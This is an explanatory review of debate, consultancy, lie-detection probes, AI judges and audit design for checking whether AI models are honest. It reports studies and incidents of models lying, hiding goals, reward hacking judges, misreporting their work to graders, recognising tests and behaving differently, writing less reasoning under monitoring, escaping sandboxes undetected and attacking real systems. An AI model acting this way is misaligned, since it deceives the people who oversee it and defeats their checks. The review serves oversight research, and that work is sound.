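Debate is one way to help judges who can't see the relevant evidence. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single speaker who argues for an answer that may be wrong. A debate judge can instead read the arguments without questioning either model.

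### Debate and consultancy

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The judges saw only the speakers' arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. Most of the speakers were student debaters, standing in for more capable future models. In consultancy, the speaker had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge knew this.

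*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the speaker. The speaker wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a scoring model picked the most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the right one of two answers.

| Experiment | Speakers | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
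| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human speakers and often repeated itself. It was also a poor liar, fooling judges only 13% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. When it defended the right answer, judges believed it 74% of the time. If half the human consultants were honest, as the design intended, judges accepted about 64% of the human consultants' answers and 44% of GPT-4's. Judges who talk with a speaker can therefore lean towards disbelief when they expect lies and the speaker lies badly.

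### What an opponent adds

In both experiments, the most common reason for a wrong verdict in consultancy was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. It contributed to 52% of the mistakes in Michael's experiment and 74% in Khan's. A dishonest consultant could quote the story accurately while avoiding the passages that contradicted its answer. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or there was none.

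In debate, an opponent who has read the story does this probing and wins by doing it well. The judge doesn't have to be a skilled examiner but does have to pay attention. Inattention contributed to 38% of the wrong debate verdicts in Michael's experiment and 25% in Khan's. More often, the speaker defending the right answer had failed to use the best evidence.

When no opponent argues back, arguments for true answers may be little more persuasive than arguments for false ones. Jones and colleagues had models argue for answers to difficult quiz questions, and people who were unsure found the arguments for true and false answers equally persuasive. Arguments for false answers were less persuasive than those for true answers only when the person was already confident of the correct answer.

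Some of the benefit of debate comes simply from hearing both sides. Suppose a judge with no leaning towards belief or disbelief is right about single speakers a share *p* of the time. When choosing between two speakers, that judge should be right

Φ(√2 × z(*p*))

of the time, even if neither speaker responds to the other. This raises 74% to 82% and 78% to 86%, close to the 84% and 88% that human judges actually scored in debate. For Khan's AI judges it raises 54% only to 56%, far short of 76%, although 54% may understate their ability if they tended to believe whatever the consultant said.

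Hearing both sides can't fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy. As Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A fairer comparison would let the judge hear two separate consultants, one for each answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on judges' tendency to favour what they already believe, notes that one group tried this "double consultancy" and found it the strongest of their alternatives to debate.

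As in the *RogueAI* game, a debate judge has to choose between two speakers, so a general tendency to trust can't affect the score. That tendency can affect the score in consultancy, where the judge hears only one speaker. These experiments had that speaker defend a wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues note that an ordinary trained model may be right more often than that, which would raise a trusting judge's score.

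These studies measure honesty only indirectly, because the judge's task is to find the right answer and the researchers decide which speaker defends it. A speaker can lie while defending the right answer, or use only true quotations to mislead the judge into accepting the wrong one. In 8% of the wrong debate verdicts in Michael's experiment, the speaker defending the right answer had been caught saying something false. The judges also knew that the speakers were playing assigned parts, so a verdict against a speaker was little evidence of whether that speaker would be honest in other circumstances.

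### Asking questions or only reading

Khan and colleagues also compared human judges who took part in the exchange with those who only read it. In debate, some judges read a finished transcript, while others could comment or ask questions after each round. The two groups were equally accurate. In consultancy, judges either questioned the model themselves or read an exchange in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions, and again their accuracy did not differ significantly.

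This evidence is unusually relevant because the same 21 people served in both roles and knew in both that the speaker might be wrong. But the design wasn't yoked, since the conversations they only read were different from the ones in which they asked questions. In debate, the opponent may already have asked most of what a judge would want to know. In consultancy, judges had trouble extracting evidence, which suggests that their questions were no better than GPT-4-Turbo's. Neither result rules out that a skilled examiner would benefit from asking questions.

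AI judges gained even less from asking questions in a debate. Every AI judge that Khan and colleagues tested became less accurate when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters. In consultancies, more rounds of questions made AI judges less willing to believe the consultant, whether the consultant's answer was right or wrong, but improved their overall accuracy.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out conditions under which a person questioning a single model could reliably catch a false claim. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check incorrectly. In an invented example, a false claim that survives each check 40% of the time, allowing for human mistakes, would survive five independent checks about 1% of the time. But if the model can avoid the same piece of evidence in every answer, the checks aren't independent,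 and five may be little better than one.

### Later replications and failures

Debate did well in the early experiments partly because the speakers had a text that the judge couldn't see and could support their claims with verifiable quotations from it. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate in both formats. Later experiments in which debaters had no privileged text gave mixed results, and debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge the question without a debate.

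*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate outperformed consultancy for both human and AI judges of claims about COVID-19. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

The newest experiment supports debate less strongly than its headline result suggests. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group began below chance, and its final score wasn't clearly above chance. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few to show that the nine-point gap between the final scores was real.

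The AI judges in that experiment already knew most of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this may have been due to chance. The accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, a drop that was not due to chance.

These experiments used debate to help a judge reach one verdict. In training, a model has thousands of attempts to find the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge read only the solution, rewards kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's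 best accuracy was only about two points higher with the critic (74.7% against 72.6%), but it did not decline afterwards.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until the researchers limited the length. Kenton and colleagues cite another group whose critic won with spurious objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight methods in which debate was the most successful at a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

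### Panellists and models on a game show

Human panellists and AI readers have judged the same conversations from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and four panellists questioned them and voted on which one was real. The real person had to answer truthfully, while the two impostors could lie. The contestants shared $250 for every wrong vote, so even the real one had a reason to be unhelpful.

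Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, gave transcripts of 150 games from the 1950s to several language models. The panellists had been right 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 34.7% when asked directly and 39.3% when it first labelled each answer and then used the labels to choose. The labels recorded whether an answer contradicted the known facts about the real person or seemed ambiguous, overconfident or half-true.

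GPT-4's score of 39.3% is based on 150 games, so it has a margin of error of about eight points either way. GPT-4 may have matched the panellists or done no better than chance. Its score was also one of the highest among many set-ups. The panellists' 600 votes are clearer evidence that they could do somewhat better than guessing.

The panellists could also see and hear the contestants. They looked for a swimmer's tan, and in one game all four recognized the real contestant's Southern accent, while the model chose somebody else. The transcripts even left out exchanges in other languages, such as a request to answer in French so that the panellist could hear the accent, and these may have been among the programme's most diagnostic questions. As in the comparison by Hager and colleagues, no people read the transcripts.

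Hazra and Majumder suggest that the model might complement people, because all four panellists chose wrongly in 10 of the 59 games it got right. But if panellists made their mistakes independently of each other and of the model, there would be about seven such games anyway. The models' choices were also highly correlated with each other (0.7). This may be the more useful finding, because it means that consulting several models would have added less than consulting the same number of independent judges.

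### Follow-up questions as a lie test

An examiner can also ask questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after it made a statement that might be false. Some mentioned lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some concerned simple facts, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A simple statistical classifier then used the pattern of answers to estimate whether the statement was a lie.

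The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so one answer couldn't influence the next. An interviewer can't do this with a person. A transcript reader with access to the same model and its instructions can also question the model without having been present at the original conversation, by restarting it at any point and asking questions from there.

The classifier was trained only on lies that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was close to 1 on new lies of that kind. It fell to 0.76 in role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but was not told to, such as selling dogs from an unhealthy breed. On sycophantic answers it was 0.42, below chance. Using the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no", instead of the words alone, raised the AUC on sycophantic answers to 0.74.

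Asking directly was useless, because GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?" It also maintained its lies in more than 80% of follow-up exchanges. The unrelated questions seem to work by detecting whether the model is disposed to go on lying. The classifier can therefore flag a model as lying when it has been told to lie but hasn't yet done so, or miss a lie if the model has since been told to be truthful. The classifier also needs a threshold, and the best threshold varied between settings.

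Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, combined a follow-up question with probes of a model's internal activity. They asked "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in first "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and compared the probe's readings for the two replies. They also distinguished known falsehoods that contradict the conversation or its logs, which a careful reader can find, from those that contradict only what the model believes, which take knowledge of the model to judge.

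To test the second kind, the researchers trained two models to have different hidden goals and had both deny the same goal, so only one was lying. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, the two models' transcripts had the same structure. A probe distinguished the lie from the true denial with an AUC of 0.995. Nobody could have done so from the denial alone, whether they read it as an observer or received it in conversation.

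Monitors that read text did almost as well as probes when they had a record of the agent's actions. In SHADE-Arena, which tests agents with secret side tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read the actions without the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes worked in a hidden-goal test where an earlier group had found probes ineffective, but the models in such tests were built for research. The probes are also designed to detect statements the model believes are false, so they don't test for true but misleading statements.

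### Truth bias and shared errors in AI judges

An AI reader can be biased towards believing what it reads, even though it doesn't have to be polite or keep a conversation going. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* collected 39,200 verdicts from four AI models on written statements and interview transcripts, half of them deceptive. The models were right 54.6% of the time and judged 58.3% of the statements true. Both figures are close to the human averages in Bond and DePaulo's review.

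The bias was easy to change. Judges instructed to apply truth-default theory called 88.1% of the statements true. Those told to apply the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable detail as a sign of lying, called only 32.2% true. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8% across seven theories. The instructions told the judges how to decide when they were unsure, but did little to help them tell lies from truths. Earlier research cited in the paper found that AI judges believed almost everything, even when prompted to be suspicious.

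AI judges make other errors that have little to do with honesty. Khan and colleagues found that their judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and was more than 98% confident both times. Human judges of the same debates tended to be underconfident.

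Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the models they monitor. If a judge and a speaker learned the same false belief, the judge would have no reason to question it. None of these experiments tests this directly. Khan's AI judges showed no clear preference for debaters built on the judge's own model, but an impartial judge can still share a debater's blind spots.

There is better evidence that copies of one judge share errors with each other. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Taking a majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts improved accuracy in Khan's debates by about four points, and further votes added nothing. Pooling several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88%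 to between 95% and 98%. But the people may have read different debates on the same question, in which case pooling would have averaged out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'.

Letting copies of a model discuss a case can even make their judgments less accurate. Carro and colleagues gave panels of AI judges opposing beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate and then had them deliberate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven drawn from different models, with different personas. In panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

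## Designing feedback and audit procedures

Developers and auditors can gain more by combining judges who have different information, because judges who make the same mistakes add little to each other's verdicts. The evidence from the studies of people and models is much stronger for some ways of doing this than for others.

### Collecting feedback

A developer could collect two judgements of each sampled conversation. The user rates it as usual, and a reader with the tool logs, source documents and a search engine separately checks what the model claimed. When Claude wrongly called the revenue report verified, a user might have given the response a thumbs-up before running the report, while a reader with the log would have seen the problem at once.

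The evidence that an outside reader needs to see the log is fairly strong. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the passage experiments, training improved the model's answers only if the model and its judge could see the whole passage. The evidence that an outside reader judges better than a user with the same material is weak, since experiments on human lies found little difference between observers and people in the conversation. Most of the benefit should therefore come from the log, and developers should also show it to the user if they can.

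The reader should record a verdict before seeing the user's rating or an AI model's opinion. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers to questions on which it was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. Most of the questions were not about deception, so this is only moderate evidence for keeping the judgements independent.

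Users could also rate a conversation again once they know how things turned out, which might be the next morning for the revenue report or a week later for a message to a relative. The support for this is indirect, but studies of everyday lies, of Claude users' regrets and of models that gave wrong quiz answers all suggest that people often recognize a problem only after learning something from outside the conversation.

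A second rating can't correct beliefs that are never tested, such as a belief in a conspiracy. It would also mislead the developer if mainly angry users replied. The developer should therefore choose at random which users to ask and count those who don't answer.

Helpfulness and honesty need separate scores, because in a single score an answer's pleasantness can make up for its falsehood. The case for separating them is good, since capability and honesty diverged in MASK, and noticing a sales pitch did not significantly change what Salvi's shoppers chose. The case for trusting users with the honesty score is much weaker, because people in Hackenburg's experiments did not notice false claims and Cheng's participants credited a flattering model with more integrity. A developer who added the question "Was the assistant honest?" might therefore reward flattery in both scores.

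Asking the reader about particular claims would be safer. For each important claim, the reader could record whether the log or a source supports it and whether the model had already seen anything that contradicted it. A claim that contradicts the model's own test results is better evidence of dishonesty than an unsupported claim, which may be an honest mistake. Even then, the model may have overlooked the results.

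A fact-checker can settle cases in which the user and the reader disagree. Checking the cases in which an AI judge is unsure doesn't seem to work for deception. On the three deception tests that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted whether its verdict was right no better than chance (AUC of about 0.50). On two of the tests, people and the model tended to make different mistakes, so comparing their verdicts might be more useful, but the evidence for this is weak. Across all the subjects in the study, the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. The best way of combining their answers added 0.4 percentage points, and the study was far too small to show that such a gain was real.

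Disagreements would also be common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are deceptive, and that a trusting user and a neutral reader, each with a d′ of 0.5, judge them all. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 450 conversations, 26 of them deceptive. Both will accept another 12 deceptive conversations, which will never reach the fact-checker. If the reader had the log and, as a result, caught 95% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones, the judges would disagree on about 260 conversations and both accept only one or two deceptive ones. Even then, the developer should check a random sample of the conversations that both judges approved.

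### Conducting an audit

Instead of relying on users to ask good questions, an auditor can have trained examiners question the model, then have readers who don't know the examiners' verdicts judge the record. There is strong evidence that questioning methods matter with human liars, but this hasn't been tested with models. The evidence for using readers is moderate. When the interview was good, readers judged about as accurately as the interviewers, so they can provide a second opinion without much loss of accuracy.

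Readers still have to compare the model's account with what it did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. Automated graders marked some runs as cheating. After skimming those runs, peralice thought the graders had bugs, because the model's explanations seemed honest. Looking more closely, peralice found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and that the difference was material.

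Examiners should withhold what they know until the model has committed to an account, as in the strategic use of evidence. An examiner with the log could ask which tests the model ran, on which files and with what result, and then raise any discrepancies one at a time so that an honest model can explain each one. There is good evidence that human liars contradict the evidence more when they learn of it late, but mixed evidence that this makes judges more accurate. Extending the technique to models is an inference. If the log is in the model's context, the model can fit its answers to the log whether or not the examiner mentions it, so records that the model can't read, such as a server's own log, are more useful.

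An examiner can also restart the same conversation with a model many times, show the model the log at the beginning of half the copies and at the end of the rest, and compare the accounts. A large difference would mean that the model's account depends on what it thinks the examiner knows. It would not prove dishonesty, since a model that had made an honest mistake might also correct it after seeing the log.

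Auditors need to observe a model's conduct, because asking about it can give them the wrong impression. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

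Auditors should also mix in cases that they already know to be honest or dishonest, so that they can measure each judge's hit rate and false alarm rate. AISI did part of this with the automated monitor that it uses to look for cheating. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand and estimated how many the monitor missed. The case for this step is mathematical and so does not depend on any one experiment. If a judge flags a share *f* of the real conversations, the estimated share that are deceptive is

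(*f* − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose a neutral reader catches 60% of lies, wrongly flags 40% of truths, and flags 41% of the conversations. Correcting for those error rates gives an estimate that 5% of the conversations contain lies. If the false alarm rate were 38%, the estimate would be 14%, and if it were 42%, the estimate would be negative. Measuring that rate on 200 known honest cases would still leave a margin of error of about seven points. Estimates are much steadier with a reader who has the log, catches 95% of lies, and wrongly flags 2% of truths. An error of one point in that reader's false alarm rate would move an estimate of 5% only to about 4% or 6%. Known cases can therefore reveal a weak judge's threshold, but they can't make its flags a useful measure of how often a model deceives.

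The known cases must also resemble the unknown ones. If auditors test a monitor only on cheating that people have found by hand, it may pass and still miss the kinds that people overlook. If they create cases by instructing a model to lie, they may get role-play instead of real deception.

### Audits in practice

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, uses two AI models to automate audits. The first starts from a short written instruction, makes up a situation and talks with the model under test as a user would, supplying the results of any tools that the tested model tries to use. The second then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

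Petri can cover far more situations than human examiners could, and it separates the examiner from the judge. But the judge can assess only the answers the examiner obtained, and both may share blind spots with the model under test. Invented tool results are another weakness, because inconsistencies in tool responses and data can allow a model to detect a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and internal use.

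Outside reviewers have often had less direct contact with the model. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation organization, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed with Anthropic (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

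Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not question the models or search the records themselves. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

METR has since gained more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. They again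 agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Giving an auditor more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders have to take much of its interpretation on trust.

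Companies can also decline to be tested. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI testing, bypassing the institute for the first time. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The evidence on human and AI judges suggests that what those auditors can do will matter more than whether they are outsiders. They will need to put their own questions to models, check the answers against logs and publish findings that the companies dislike.

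### Evaluation awareness

A model that is examined directly may recognize the test and behave differently because of it, a problem that researchers seldom have to consider in experiments on human liars. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the figure doesn't show how much the model changed its behaviour for the examiner.

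Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. For three earlier Claude models, the share was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without the awareness.

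Experiments suggest that the effect can be large. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice's results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

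If the rates were right, they would undermine an ordinary audit. A model that takes the shortcut in 34% of runs has about one chance in 4,000 of getting through 20 independent tests undetected. At 7%, it would get through almost a quarter of the time.

Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes research at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a contest. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model behaves worse in use than it did in testing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model concludes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for that conclusion. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight. XenoSpectrum's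 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

Replacing the examiner with a transcript reader doesn't solve the problem if the transcript comes from a test. The reader may be unable to tell that the model suspected a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internal activity to look for unstated awareness and experimentally change it.

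### Reading ordinary usage records

Reading records of ordinary use avoids much of this, because nobody set up the situation as a test. It is also almost the only way to check some claims about a model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make confidently. One is that a model never tried to subvert its developers while they were using it internally, which no interview could establish.

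A model can still behave differently because it expects someone to read the record. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI tells them a monitor is watching. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

Records of reasoning may also be becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written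 reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

A monitor that sees only actions can miss a lot. In AISI's least protected simulated sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

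Auditing for honesty is also difficult at scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. An AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of relevant transcripts that Anthropic discovered only while preparing files for METR, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged, just under 2%. This search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. A similar filter for dishonesty would be much harder to build, because dishonest statements don't leave traces such as the web addresses that can reveal a break-in.

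Audits intrude on users' privacy because a reader needs to see many conversations. Anthropic's researchers found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a reader would have to read about 3,900 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one such case, and many of the others would be about health, work or family. Having an AI model read first and pass on only short extracts would reduce the number of conversations that people see, but it would make the audit depend on the model's judgement. Removing names and places protects users, but it can remove the context that a judge needs to recognize a lie. A company's records of its own internal use raise fewer of these problems, but they leave out the people most likely to be misled.

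The other drawback of reading records is that they don't show how the model would have answered questions that nobody asked. The user in the collision exchange eventually asked for proof, but most users never would have. If the developer has saved the state of the conversation, an auditor can restart a copy at the doubtful claim and ask for proof as a user might. A plain follow-up question at the end of a real task should look less like a test than an invented scenario does, though this is a guess that researchers could check by measuring the model's awareness of being tested in both settings. Reading records first and then questioning restarted copies seems the best use of both roles because each covers the other's weakness, but no study has compared the combination with either method alone.

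### A yoked experiment with models

An experiment could measure how much judges gain from taking part in the conversation and how much from choosing the questions. Two people would judge each conversation, and both would see the same words. In half of the sessions, one person would chat with the model and choose the questions, and the other would only read. In the other half, the reader would choose the questions and the person chatting would type them in.

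| Session | Person chatting with the model | Person reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chooses the questions | Has no control |
| Relayed | Types the reader's questions | Chooses the questions |

Let *r* be the average gain in accuracy from taking part and *c* the average gain from choosing the questions. The person chatting should lead the reader by *r* + *c* in ordinary sessions and by *r* − *c* in relayed sessions. The average of the two leads is *r*, and half the difference between them is *c*. If the person chatting led by six points in ordinary sessions and trailed by two in relayed ones, taking part would add two points and choosing the questions would add four.

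Every session would begin from a saved conversation in which an agent had just reported on its work. A hidden log would show whether the report was true, and the judges would decide whether it was honest. The researchers should pay both judges equally for correct verdicts, so that they have the same stake, and collect verdicts as soon as the conversation ends. They could then give both judges twenty minutes with the transcript and ask again, to measure separately how much the extra time helps.

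Natural cases would be better than instructed lies but slow to collect. Anthropic's sample contained 16 false reports of completed or verified work in 886 uses, and at that rate a developer would have to search about 43,000 uses to find 770 such reports. The researchers would also have to exclude honest mistakes, for example by keeping only cases where the model had already seen a result that contradicted its report. They could start several conversations from each saved case, but the judgements would then be less independent.

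For a comparison between two groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 54% from 60% requires an *n* of about 1,060. If each person judges ten conversations, that person's verdicts will be somewhat alike, so *n* must be larger. With a within-judge correlation of 0.05, it rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, to about 1,540.

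That means 154 people chatting and 154 reading, with 1,540 conversations split equally between ordinary and relayed sessions. The same 308 people would be enough to compare those who chose the questions with those who didn't. Comparing only the two people in ordinary sessions would take twice as many participants and conversations for the same statistical power. These numbers are probably a little high, because two judges of the same conversation will tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the difference between them easier to measure.

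The researchers should report d′ and the response threshold for every group, as well as percent correct. An experiment of this size could detect an advantage large enough to change how developers assign judges, but not a two-point difference between the roles, since telling 52% from 54% would take about 9,800 independent judgements in each group.
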